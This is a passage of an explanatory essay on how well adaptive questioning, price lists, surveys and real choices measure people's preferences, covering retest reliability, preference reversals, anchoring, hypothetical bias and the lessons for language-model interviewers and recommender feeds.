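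The standard errors are between .04 and .06, so DOSE's lead over the price lists is probably not due to chance. Its lead over the risky project is less certain. DOSE's results were also about as stable for people who chose inconsistently as for those who chose consistently, while price-list results were less stable for inconsistent people. We would expect this pattern if DOSE were filtering out slips.

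A correlation of .45 is still modest. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was more risk averse than 84% of people in spring would be expected to score higher than only about 67% in autumn. With a correlation of .28, the figure would be 61%.

The survey also does not isolate the benefit of choosing questions well. DOSE combined ten choices about risk and loss, whereas each price list produced a single switching point, so some of the extra stability may come from having more answers to average. DOSE still had the advantage in practice because it was faster. Including instructions, a typical respondent took 115 seconds to complete its risk module and 259 seconds to complete the first price list.

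Retest correlations also depend on the people and the time between tests. Chapman and colleagues cite a correlation of .21 for a price list repeated after a year. They also cite *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (Wölbert and Riedl, 2013), which retested people after five to ten weeks and found correlations of .36 to .68 for 20 price lists about risk and .61 to .68 for three measures of discounting. Some of these are well above DOSE's results. The shorter wait may explain much of the difference, but DOSE's greater stability in one survey doesn't show that adaptive questions are always more stable.

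Some of the change between tests may also be real. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens and Knoef, 2025) measured the preferences of 2,266 people daily during 2020. Risk aversion and patience varied from day to day in ways related to changes in the number of people in hospital with COVID-19. Better questions cannot remove this kind of disagreement, and a method that smoothed out these changes would be less accurate.

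### Is the rest of the disagreement noise?

A retest with the same instrument is mainly evidence of reliability, because both tests can contain the same error. Someone who disapproves of betting may refuse every gamble with a possible loss when she is tested in spring and again in autumn. DOSE will record strong loss aversion both times, even if she is willing to risk losses when she buys shares.

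A preference estimate can be reliable but have little validity outside one area of life. In Wölbert and Riedl's *Measuring time and risk preferences*, people's estimated preferences were stable and correlated well with the financial decisions they reported, but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas.

The DOSE survey allows one rough check of this kind, because it recorded who owned stocks. Stock ownership correlated −.11 with risk aversion as DOSE measured it, −.06 with the main price-list measure and −.12 with the risky-project measure. DOSE did somewhat better than the price-list measure, but no better than the risky-project task, which took about 33 seconds. Owning stocks requires money to invest, so even a perfect measure of risk aversion might not correlate strongly with it.

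Chapman and colleagues put more weight on cognitive ability. With DOSE, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less risk averse, a correlation of −.21. With the price lists, the correlation was only −.04. The researchers argue that noise had hidden the link, and they have some evidence for this, because the price lists also showed it when they kept only the people DOSE had classed as more consistent. This check used information from one instrument to interpret results from another, which a simple retest does not do. In the second wave, however, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero even among consistent people. The researchers suggest this was because people with lower scores were more likely to drop out.

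Random noise probably isn't the whole explanation, which means the two methods also differ in some systematic way. If both methods measure the same preference, and any real change over the six months affected them equally, the formula for noisy measures implies that a method with a retest correlation of .28 should show about four-fifths of the link with cognitive ability that a method with .45 shows (√(.28/.45) ≈ .79). The price lists should then have correlated about −.17 with cognitive ability, but the researchers found −.04.

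Price lists have at least one systematic fault. In a separate survey, Chapman and colleagues found that people switched in the first or last rows far more often than simulated choosers did. Results from two of the survey's lists correlated .69, but only .50 after the researchers removed people who repeatedly switched at the ends. Such a habit looks like a stable preference in a retest. Defenders of DOSE can fairly cite this fault as another reason to prefer their method, but the fault is method variance rather than random error.

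DOSE may have systematic faults too. Its questions involve simple arithmetic, so the link between its estimates and cognitive ability could partly reflect how people handle arithmetic when they gamble. The researchers tried to rule out confusion and found that people with high and low reasoning scores took about the same time over the questions, and that removing the fastest respondents hardly changed the results. These checks make careless or confused answering a less likely explanation, but they don't show whether the same people would make the same choices in a different format.

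The two formats also give different estimates of risk aversion. One of the price lists offered a coin toss between $2 and $8. Someone with the median risk aversion in DOSE would value that gamble at about $4.70, while the median from the price list is a little over $3. Chapman and colleagues attribute the lower risk aversion in DOSE to its use of single choices instead of lists. If they are right, asking more questions in either format would make its estimate more precise but wouldn't close the gap.

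For loss aversion, the averages agree better. *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019), a revised version of the paper, reports a median λ of 1.84 among 369 students who took nearly the same survey. That is within the range of averages from other methods, 1.5 to 2.5, which also come mostly from students. The surprising median of 0.99 for the general public in the national survey therefore probably reflects who took part more than how DOSE works. But two methods can agree on a group's average and still rank its members quite differently. The 2019 paper also reports that the model fits 88% of people's choices, but the estimates came from those same choices, so this is weak evidence of how well the model would predict others.

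### How developers score language-model interviewers

The language-model systems of 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to open-ended conversation, but their developers have so far offered less evidence than there is for DOSE.

Systems that estimate preferences are often scored on how narrow the posterior becomes, or on how few questions they need to narrow it. These scores help limit the burden of questioning, but a system with a wrong model can do well on them. Tests of the investment adviser GUIDE and of the clarifying-question system by Montazeralghaem and colleagues compared each system's estimates with the known preferences of simulated users.

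A harder test is to predict answers to items left out of the questioning, as VISTA aims to do. Qiu and colleagues used real people's choices, but only from a single session. None of these scores depends on what a user does a month later, so a system could get the highest score on all of them and still lack even the retest evidence that DOSE has.

### What would count as convergent evidence

The participants in the DOSE survey completed all the measures in both waves, which allows a much stronger comparison. A researcher could correlate participants' risk aversion from DOSE in spring with their risk aversion from the price lists in autumn. A shared format or a passing mood could not raise this correlation. If the two methods measured the same preference and differed only in random error, the correlation should be about √(.45 × .28), or .35. A result close to .35 would be good evidence that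 DOSE measures the same preference as the price lists, but more precisely. A result of .15 would mean that much of what each method measures reliably is specific to that method. The correlation should also be clearly higher than the one between risk aversion from DOSE and patience from the price lists. Otherwise, it could reflect something general, such as care in answering.

Both of those methods still consist of questions about small sums of money. To test whether sharper estimates are better guides to what people want, a researcher could randomly assign users of the travel assistant to two groups. One group would answer twelve questions chosen for their expected information gain, and the other would answer twelve drawn at random from the same set. After some months, the researcher would check which group's estimates better predicted the hotels that people booked by themselves. If adaptive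 questions remove error that matters outside the session, the first group's bookings should be easier to predict. If they only make the estimates narrower, both groups' bookings should be about equally easy to predict.

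## The view that preferences are built by the question

Many psychologists doubt that people have a ready preference about most of the things they are asked. They think a person who faces an unfamiliar question works out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and a different question brings other things to mind. Two ways of measuring a traveller's taste for quiet can then disagree even if neither contains a mistake. Sharper questions help if each traveller already has such a taste and the only difficulty is measuring it.

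*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) states this view in general terms. It begins with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The DOSE method is like the first umpire, because it assumes there is a fact that people report with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third. He limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles, so people may still have settled tastes in everyday matters like tea and coffee.

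### Two bets and two ways of asking

If a preference exists before anyone asks about it, two equivalent ways of asking should rank the options in the same order. Slovic calls this procedure invariance. It holds for weight, where the heavier of two objects on a pan balance is also the heavier on a sliding scale.

In 1968 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices people put on the same gambles depended mainly on the amounts of money. They reasoned that a person might choose one bet and yet put a higher price on another. In 1971 they reported experiments in which people did exactly that, and they later repeated the test on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets from the casino, with chips worth 25 cents each, looked like this:

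| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 chances in 12 of 12 chips | 1 chance in 12 of 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 chances in 12 of 79 chips | 10 chances in 12 of 5 chips | 9 chips |

Each player first chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. That included 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet, so the figure for those who had chosen the long shot must have been about 89%. For this pair, then, a player's choice barely predicted which bet she would price higher. About nine in ten mismatches came from players who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, whereas random slips would have produced mismatches in both directions.

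This kind of inconsistency can cost money. A hypothetical player values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but prefers the safer bet in a direct choice. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She has lost 4 chips without playing either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could do this to people who persisted in the pattern.

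The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen objections and designed their experiments to address them. They paid people according to their answers, allowed them to state no preference, checked whether they were treating the prices as a bargaining move, and had economists run the sessions in case psychologists were influencing people's behavior. The reversals remained. Other economists also found many reversals when they raised the payoffs or put the cash on a desk in front of the participants. Careless answering is therefore unlikely to explain the reversals.

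### Why choosing and pricing disagree

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the source of the reversals in 1990 by adding a sum of cash to the usual pair of bets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone prices the long shot at $9 and the safer bet at $5. The researchers then ask her to choose between each bet and $7 in cash. If she takes the $7 over the long shot, she has priced the long shot above what she will accept for it in a choice. Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals. Only 10% of these came from circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A). In the other 90%, pricing and choosing disagreed, and by far the most common reason was a high price for the long shot. Slovic adds that "overpricing" describes only the direction of the gap and does not imply that the choice is the true preference.

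One explanation for the high prices is that people answering in dollars pay more attention to whatever is already in dollars. When researchers replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The same explanation predicts reversals even when there is no risk. People chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher price on the later, larger payment.

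A second explanation concerns the most important attribute. In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Each answer implied a preference. For example, someone who said the more expensive programme would have to cost less than its actual $55 million to match the other should choose the cheaper one. Only 4% of people gave answers that implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

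Tversky and his colleagues proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they fill in a matching value. "It saves more lives" is a good reason for a choice, and people can use it without deciding what a life is worth in dollars, as they must when matching. In this account, which psychologists call contingent weighting, the weights in a person's utility function depend on the task.

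For hotel rooms, the value of a room might be

value = w × quietness − price

where w is the number of dollars the traveller would give up for one point of quietness. As an illustration with invented numbers, one room scores 8 for quietness and costs $140, and another scores 4 and costs $100. If w is 12 when she chooses, the extra quiet is worth $48 to her and costs $40, so she takes the quiet room. If w is 7 when she matches, she will say that the quiet room should cost $128 for the two to be equally good, which implies that at $140 she would take the noisy one. An assistant that asked only one kind of question could become very sure of a w near 12, or very sure of a w near 7. No single value fits both sets of answers, so an assistant that assumes one w for all purposes has a misspecified model. Contingent weighting also predicts which way the error goes. If quiet is the more important attribute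 to her, an assistant that learns from choices will overestimate what she would say she is willing to pay for it.

### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

Reversals appear when someone compares two channels. A system with only one channel sees consistent answers, and that consistency can be misleading.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their US social security number into a price, so that 25 became $25, and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases, under rules that made an honest answer the best one. A social security number has no bearing on the value of a keyboard, but it had a large effect on the answers, as these average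 prices show:

| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Psychologists call a number that pulls later answers towards it an anchor. Despite the anchor's effect on their prices, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. They behaved as if they knew how the products compared but not what any of them was worth. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices. If the first price she is asked about falls within that range, she has no clear answer but gives one anyway, and her later answers stay consistent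 with it. Someone who agrees to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will naturally name a higher price for the better one.

A second experiment used an unpleasant sound, which participants heard before they priced it, so they knew what they were being paid to endure. The researchers first asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they wanted for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40, and their prices did not converge over the nine rounds. Across all the groups, the average price rose with the length of the sound, from 28 to 49 to 66 cents, and the ratios between these prices were about the same whichever amount people had first been asked about.

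The order of the questions mattered too. In another experiment, which used longer sounds, two groups priced the same 300-second sound in their second round. The group that had started with a shorter sound wanted $5.56, while the group that had started with a longer one wanted $3.65. A further experiment gave people three different anchors in sequence, and the first affected the final price more than the last. A system that assumes a fixed preference and updates with Bayes's rule gives the first answer no special role, so it would miss this order effect.

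A travel assistant could produce the same pattern. In an invented example, it first asks one traveller whether she would pay $15 extra for a quiet room, and first asks another with the same tastes whether she would pay $60. Each then gives eleven sensible answers, offering more for a very quiet room than for a fairly quiet one. The two posteriors become equally narrow but centre on different amounts. Further questions in the same session would confirm each estimate, because each traveller remembers the first price she was asked about.

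Measuring the same preference another way might expose the problem. After the 300-second experiment, participants ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. People with high anchors had asked for much more money ($5.76 on average, against $3.55), but they did not rank the sound as more annoying. In the experiment with three anchors, people also chose between the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vice. The anchors had no statistically detectable effect on this choice, though with 44 participants the experiment could have detected only a large one.

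These results also limit the case that questions construct preferences, because people's comparisons stayed consistent even as the prices they gave changed. Some of that consistency may reveal little about individuals. Nearly everyone prefers better wine to ordinary wine, so a model that predicted this preference for one student would have predicted it just as well for the others.

### Weaker anchors and more practice

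Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product test in a laboratory, using random numbers from a computer as anchors. They ran it three times, with 78 or 79 usable participants each time, and asked for selling prices twice and buying prices once. The original correlations between anchor and price ranged from .32 to .52. The highest new correlation was .21, and most were close to zero. In a fourth experiment, 108 people priced simple lotteries, and no correlation was higher than .08. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that anchoring is real but small. They suggest that it disappears for things people know well, and they count lotteries among these.

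Their procedure differed from the original. It took place in a laboratory instead of a classroom, included some different products, and used a random number as the anchor. A random number may seem less meaningful than part of one's own social security number, which a third of participants in an earlier study had thought was informative. But if the effect depends on details like these, it is less general than the 2003 results suggested. A separate attempt to replicate the experiment with annoying sounds also found weaker effects, too small to distinguish from chance.

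In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate anchoring effect overall, smaller than in the early work. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of anchoring more generally, reports a large average effect, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number. Maniadis also found stronger effects for anchors that were not random. This matters for assistants because their opening question usually mentions a plausible price, not a random one. But a plausible price also carries information about the market, so a traveller who follows it may be learning and not just reacting to a number.

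The weak results with lotteries do not settle the wider dispute, because researchers first found preference reversals with gambles and have studied them most there. A random number may fail to change the price people put on a gamble even though they still rank two gambles in opposite orders when pricing them and when choosing between them. Reversals are the stronger of the two lines of evidence that preferences are constructed.

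Plott later offered a different reply, known as the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to discover them, so their first answers in a laboratory are given while they are still learning. The best support for this in Slovic's review comes from two studies in which reversals finally disappeared. Both used markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

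However, consistency alone does not prove that people have discovered their preferences, because those who lose money by contradicting themselves may simply learn to stop. If people are discovering a preference they already had, those who start from different anchors should arrive at the same valuation. Ariely and colleagues tested something close to this by having 53 students bid in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening to the sound. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but groups with a high anchor stayed well above groups with a low one. For the 60-second sound, the average bid was $2.11 in the high-anchor groups and $0.67 in the low-anchor groups. The students apparently learned from each other, and everyone in a group had seen the same anchor. The test is not decisive, since these auctions did not punish inconsistency and nine rounds may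 be too few.

Hotels probably offer better conditions for learning than either kind of experiment. Someone who sleeps badly above a busy road gets feedback the next morning, and a frequent traveller gets such feedback dozens of times a year. By contrast, a patient choosing between two operations may never make that choice again.

### An interview about social media feeds

Conversational systems can shape a user's answers in more ways than a question about price can, because they also suggest things the user might want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, studied this with 400 people in the United States who designed a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to an interview with a language model, which asked about the feed's purpose, its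 topics and the qualities of a good post, with examples. The other half wrote a second description with the help of a short list of things to consider. Each participant then rated the top twenty posts from their first feed and the top twenty from their second.

Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred their first feed and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed. People who had only the written list were about evenly divided between their two feeds.

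Popowski and colleagues conclude from these results, and from what participants did in the interviews, that people's preferences are often "constructed during the interaction". Participants adopted, edited or rejected the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied them word for word. Some also answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and the researchers warn that a system can read too much into such answers.

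But the feed results would look much the same if the interview had only helped people express what they already wanted. The researchers describe the main obstacle as an "articulation gap", which suggests that there was something to articulate. Some participants had plainly left out facts they knew, such as which city they meant by "my community". The same doubt applies to *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a small study of a writing tool with sliders for changing the style of a draft. Of its 16 participants, 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes. They may have formed a new preference when they saw the sliders, or recognised an old one that they had never put into words.

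One result from the feed study is harder to explain by saying that the interview helped people express preferences they already had. Both groups wrote their first descriptions before the random assignment, so their first feeds should have been about equally good. Yet the interviewed participants gave the posts in those feeds lower ratings. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great in the group without an interview. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted and so become more demanding. Alternatively, the first feed may have looked worse next to a better one, since people rated both in the same session. Either way, the interview or the feed it produced affected how people judged posts that the interview had no part in selecting. The study measured nothing after that session, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

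### What this means for the check

If people construct a preference separately in each channel, one channel can fail to predict the other even when both measurements are accurate. The traveller may tell the assistant that quiet matters most and then book a noisy room because she has no single taste underlying both her answer and her booking. The assistant's estimate could still be a good description of how she answers questions about pairs of rooms, but not of what she wants in general.

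This view also makes agreement between measures harder to interpret. If a rating form and a dialogue both begin by mentioning busy roads, they may lead the person to build the same concern twice. Independent measures therefore need to differ in what they bring to mind, not only in the form of the answer.

This theory could explain any result if agreement counts as evidence of a settled preference and disagreement as evidence of a constructed one. Researchers can guard against this by predicting the direction of a disagreement in advance, as they did with the long shots and the road safety programmes. They can also predict that settled preferences will agree across channels more than unfamiliar ones. For example, a researcher could record how many nights each traveller spent in hotels during the past year, before any questioning, and then compare the estimates from the dialogue with later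 bookings. The estimates should predict bookings better for frequent travellers than for people planning their first trip. Inexperienced people may also give noisier answers, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

The discovered preference hypothesis makes the same prediction, so a positive result would not show which view is right. A negative result would count against both, though it would surprise some researchers less than others. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the researchers who ran the 2003 experiments, suggests that people may not reliably know whether an experience is pleasant, even a familiar one.

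If preferences are constructed, a good interview should help people form them. Slovic quotes a comparison of survey designers to architects who build a defensible statement of value, rather than archaeologists who dig one up. Popowski and colleagues similarly advise designers to present suggestions as provisional and to let users revise earlier answers. A traveller who has compared several rooms and changed her mind twice may end up with a view she is happy to act on. Her booking would then test whether that view lasted.

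The booking page is also a way of asking. If it sorts rooms by price, the traveller can compare prices easily but has to read the reviews to find out about noise. If she takes a cheap room on a busy road, she may have wanted it all along, or the page may have helped build that preference, just as the assistant's questions helped build the one she expressed in her answers.

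## The view that unprompted choices should decide

People who would let unprompted choices decide point out that a traveller has to pay for the room she books and sleep in it, even if the booking page influenced her choice, while she gives up nothing by telling an assistant that quiet matters. They also point out that developers build preference estimates for a purpose. If the assistant is there to find rooms the traveller will want to book, and she keeps booking other ones, its estimate has failed, even if it closely matches her answers on a rating form. The estimate may match the form only because she described herself the same way there as in her dialogue with the assistant.

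Supporters of this view have a reply to the claim that people build preferences while answering. Even if the traveller forms one preference in the interview and a different one on the booking page, the one she forms on the booking page determines where she sleeps and what she pays.

The underlying assumption, which economists call revealed preference, is that if someone could have had either of two options and takes one, her choice shows that she prefers it. A stated preference is what a person says she wants or would choose. The assistant's twelve questions ask the traveller to choose between rooms, but her answers are stated preferences because she doesn't book any of the rooms.

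### Prices with and without a bill

Some of the clearest evidence that what people say they prefer can be a poor guide to what they choose comes from studies of what they pay. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a product, then compare the answers with what people pay when the sale is real. The difference is called hypothetical bias.

Measuring the real figure takes care because buyers have a reason to name a low price when the seller is listening. An incentive-compatible method removes that reason by making an honest answer the buyer's best choice. The best-known examples are an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964.

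In an invented example of the lottery, a quiet room is worth an extra $30 to the traveller. She names the most she would pay for the upgrade, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the upgrade at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't have it. If she names $40 and the computer draws $35, she pays $5 more than the upgrade is worth to her. If she names $20 and the computer draws $25, she misses the chance to buy it for $5 less than it is worth to her. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price, so she does best by naming $30.

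In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) pooled 77 studies with about 45,000 observations. On average, hypothetical willingness to pay was 21% higher than real willingness to pay. The gap was larger for expensive products, for speciality goods that people search hard for, and in studies that measured both in the same people.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was about 10 percentage points higher for indirect methods, in which researchers infer a price from people's choices between products, than for direct questions. Many marketing researchers expect indirect methods to be more accurate. The travel assistant's paired rooms are an indirect method, so a developer should be wary of any dollar value for quiet inferred from them. If the assistant infers that the traveller would pay $36 extra when her real limit is $30, it will wrongly expect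 her to take a quiet room that costs $33 more. A developer could scale every estimate down, but the 21% is an average over many products and people, and one traveller may exaggerate far more or not at all.

Real stakes do not guarantee a firm preference either. The students in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues answered under incentive-compatible rules, but the prices they gave still correlated with their social security numbers. Such rules remove a reason to misstate a value, but a person may not have a definite value to state.

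### Survey answers and secret ballots

Surveys might get a price wrong and still identify which features matter to people. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) tested this against real votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, education, country of origin and language skills, then cast a secret ballot. The researchers knew what the leaflets contained, so they could estimate how much each feature affected the votes. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than a similar applicant from the Netherlands. No other feature had nearly as large an effect as country of origin.

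In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. They based the comparison on people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in these referendums. Each person judged invented applicants in ten tasks, in one of five randomly assigned formats. Some formats used vignettes, which described each applicant in a short paragraph, and others used conjoint tables, which listed the applicant's features in rows, like a CV. Some people saw one applicant at a time and others saw two. In four formats people could accept or reject any applicant, and in the fifth they had to pick one of two.

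The researchers then compared 21 effects of applicants' features in the survey with the same effects in the votes:

| Survey format | Average difference (percentage points) | Largest difference (percentage points) | Correlation between predicted and actual rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | .44 |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | .34 |
| Two applicants, paragraphs | 3 | 15 | .29 |
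| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | .29 |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | .26 |

The paired table came closest on every measure. A model fitted to the votes themselves reached a correlation of only .58, so .44 is about three-quarters of the best these features allow. The single paragraph most resembled the real leaflets, yet it did poorly and showed no statistically clear penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. In the single-paragraph format, 72% of people accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the paired table. A travel assistant's questions can therefore be useful without looking like a booking page, as long as they make people think.

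These results count against dismissing all stated preferences as uninformative. Respondents had an obvious reason to hide a bias against certain nationalities, yet the bias appeared at almost its full size in the paired table. However, the survey was much worse at predicting how often voters would reject applicants. Answers to the paired table implied that 21% of the real applicants would fail, and 37% did. The choice of respondents also mattered, as the average difference rose to 7 points when university students and staff answered the forced-choice version.

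The comparison also can't show whether the survey estimated each person's preferences correctly, because the ballots were secret and nobody could match a person's answers to their votes. The survey recovered what influenced voters as a group, and it might have done so even if many individuals had answered one way and voted another.

A later study of hiring found much less agreement. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers who were advertising apprenticeships in Germany. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points in real hiring but made no difference in the survey.

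A wish to look fair could explain that gap, but survey answers also differed from real hiring on a less sensitive subject. Employers said they would invite university dropouts five percentage points less often than applicants who had never started a degree, yet in real hiring dropouts did no worse. The match did not improve when the researchers looked only at employers who took their time over the survey, or at those least inclined to present themselves favourably.

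Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for decisions that take little time or money than for interviews, which take more of both. That would fit the Swiss result, since voting takes little of either, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, say the results of such comparisons vary widely. A developer therefore can't treat either result as a general rule, and has to check the kind of choice the system is meant to predict.

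### Asking for reasons

Some systems ask users which features matter to them, which assumes that people know what drives their choices. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, January 2026) tested this assumption with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Participants imagined being a project manager at a technology company. Each person saw 15 pairs of email requests and chose which request in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 requests differed in urgency, the effort of replying, the sender's importance and whether the task was routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four features by how much they had mattered to their choices.

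Urgency ranked first in importance, with an average rank of 2.06, where 1 is the most important. But across the 16 requests, the correlation with how strongly people preferred help was about zero for urgency and .60 for effort. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave as they made each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort.

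Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion. Participants ranked effort second, at 2.18, almost level with urgency. With only 16 requests, a moderate effect of urgency could still produce a correlation near zero, although a separate regression found no reliable effect either.

The difference for prediction was also small. The researchers used three sets of weights to predict which request a person would choose. Predictions were right 57.7% of the time with weights based on people's rankings (40% on urgency, 30% on effort), 58.9% with equal weights, and 61.3% with weights based on behaviour (nothing on urgency, 55% on effort). The behaviour-based weights had an advantage because they apparently came from the same 750 choices they were used to predict.

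The study compared two kinds of stated preference, a general ranking and a series of hypothetical choices, so it is weaker support for the behaviour-first view than it appears. Participants had no email to answer and received no help. The mismatch between the ranking and the choices resembles the one between choosing and pricing, and is a good reason to ask about concrete cases instead of general priorities. The researchers also recommend that systems learn from what people do, but testing that would require a record of people accepting or refusing real help.

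### What a choice leaves out

Revealed preference assumes that a person noticed her options, could have had any of them and acted on what she wanted. Any of these assumptions can be false. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why real choices are not automatically better evidence than survey answers. Inattention or weak self-control may stop people from wearing a seatbelt, even if they value their lives very highly. Dangerous jobs pay more, but they also differ from safe jobs in ways that researchers can't observe, so the extra pay doesn't measure the price of risk alone. The people who take those jobs may also have unusual preferences.

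Hotel bookings have the same problems. A traveller may return to one chain out of habit, overlook the busy road on the map or find the quiet rooms full. Bookings can also lead to the same mistake as the dialogue, because the traveller who takes price as a sign of quality will probably book expensive quiet rooms too. Researchers could separate the effects of different features in the Swiss votes because the leaflets showed what voters knew about each applicant, but a booking record rarely lists what the traveller saw and rejected. Even the tasks that researchers design to measure preferences from behaviour can have low reliability.

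Weak self-control is a further problem, because a person may choose freely and with full information and still wish she had chosen differently. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may want more, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away, but a host who goes only by what guests eat will refill it every time.

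Their model gives each user two sides. A reflective side weighs whether to continue, and an impulsive side moves on to the next item automatically whenever an item appeals to it. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may still carry on, with probability p each time. The researchers call p the content's "moreishness". With v as the average value of an item to the reflective side, and W as the value of doing something else instead, a user who visits the platform can expect

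items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 2 and W is 1. When q is 0.8 and p is zero, the user watches five videos on average, and her net benefit is 5. If the platform then finds better videos and q rises to 8/9, she watches nine, and her benefit rises to 9. If the platform instead finds more moreish videos, q stays at 0.8 and p rises to 0.8. She watches nine but wanted only five of them, and her benefit falls to 1. The average visit is equally long in both cases, so a platform that saw only the length of visits couldn't tell the improvement from the harm.

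If p rises above 5/6, the expected benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting. In the platform's data, her visits get longer and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. This is hard to explain if every extra hour was a sign of satisfaction.

The model assumes that the reflective side represents what the user really wants. A strict believer in revealed preference could reject that assumption and say she watched nine videos because she wanted to watch nine. But some behaviour is still informative under the model. The reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so whether she comes back may reveal more about what she wants than how long she stays.

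### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's main feed ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. For 806 users in the United States, the researchers collected the first ten posts from this feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

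Users rated posts from the engagement feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than posts from the chronological feed, and they rated the engagement feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Time spent therefore favours the engagement feed much more clearly than users' stated wishes do, and the two measures conflict for political posts.

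These results don't show that users' answers reflected their preferences better than their behaviour did. Saying that they want to see more posts like this one is a stated preference, and some people may not like to admit that they enjoy an angry political argument. Users also judged about twenty posts in a row, which is unlike ordinary scrolling. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the engagement feed has already shown them.

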